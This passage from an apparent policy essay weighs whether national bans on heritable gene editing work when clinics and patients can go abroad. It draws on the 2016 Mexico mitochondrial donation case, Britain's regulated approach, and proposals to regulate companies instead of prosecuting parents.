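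Opponents of national bans can argue that the search for a permissive country proves them right, because the work will happen anyway and in places with less oversight. As a precedent, they can cite John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York who used donated mitochondria to help a couple avoid passing on a fatal inherited disease. Because the United States did not allow the procedure, Zhang's team transferred the embryo in Mexico, and a boy was born in 2016. The family later declined long-term monitoring, so doctors learned less from the case than they could have.

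But Britain did not hurry in response. Parliament had legalised mitochondrial donation in 2015 after years of public consultation, and the regulator approved patients one at a time. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births. A clinic in Mexico had been first, but that did not leave the British patients worse off. Absolute gains in health are generally like this, since a country that waits can adopt a treatment once others have shown that it works. Premise 2 is therefore weak for editing that prevents disease. A company that comes second may lose patents and some profits, but a family mainly wants a healthy child. Delay does harm couples who have no other option, but that harm justifies careful research and perhaps narrow exceptions rather than a race to be first.

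Premise 2 is more plausible for enhancement. If editing could safely make children much more intelligent, parents might go abroad for it because they feared their own children would fall behind, and each family that went would increase the pressure on the rest. A national ban would then mainly restrain people who could not afford to travel. Governments would have a better chance of preventing such a contest while nobody can yet offer the advantage.

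A ban on heritable editing can also work without stopping everyone. An edited child born in another country does not endanger other children, whereas one leaked virus or mirror bacterium could spread around the world. If a hundred couples go abroad and thousands stay at home, the ban has still protected the children of those who stayed. Companies are searching for another jurisdiction despite the expense of moving a laboratory, doctors and patients, which suggests that the bans are having an effect.

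Their search does show that bans limited to a country's own clinics are incomplete. Governments could also forbid companies based in their territory from funding or organising the procedure abroad. Italy went further with surrogacy in 2024, making it a crime for Italians to use a surrogate in another country. Prosecuting parents for gene editing would have a serious drawback, because they might hide how their child was conceived, and doctors may need to know that to treat the child. Rules aimed at companies, investors and doctors would avoid most of that problem.
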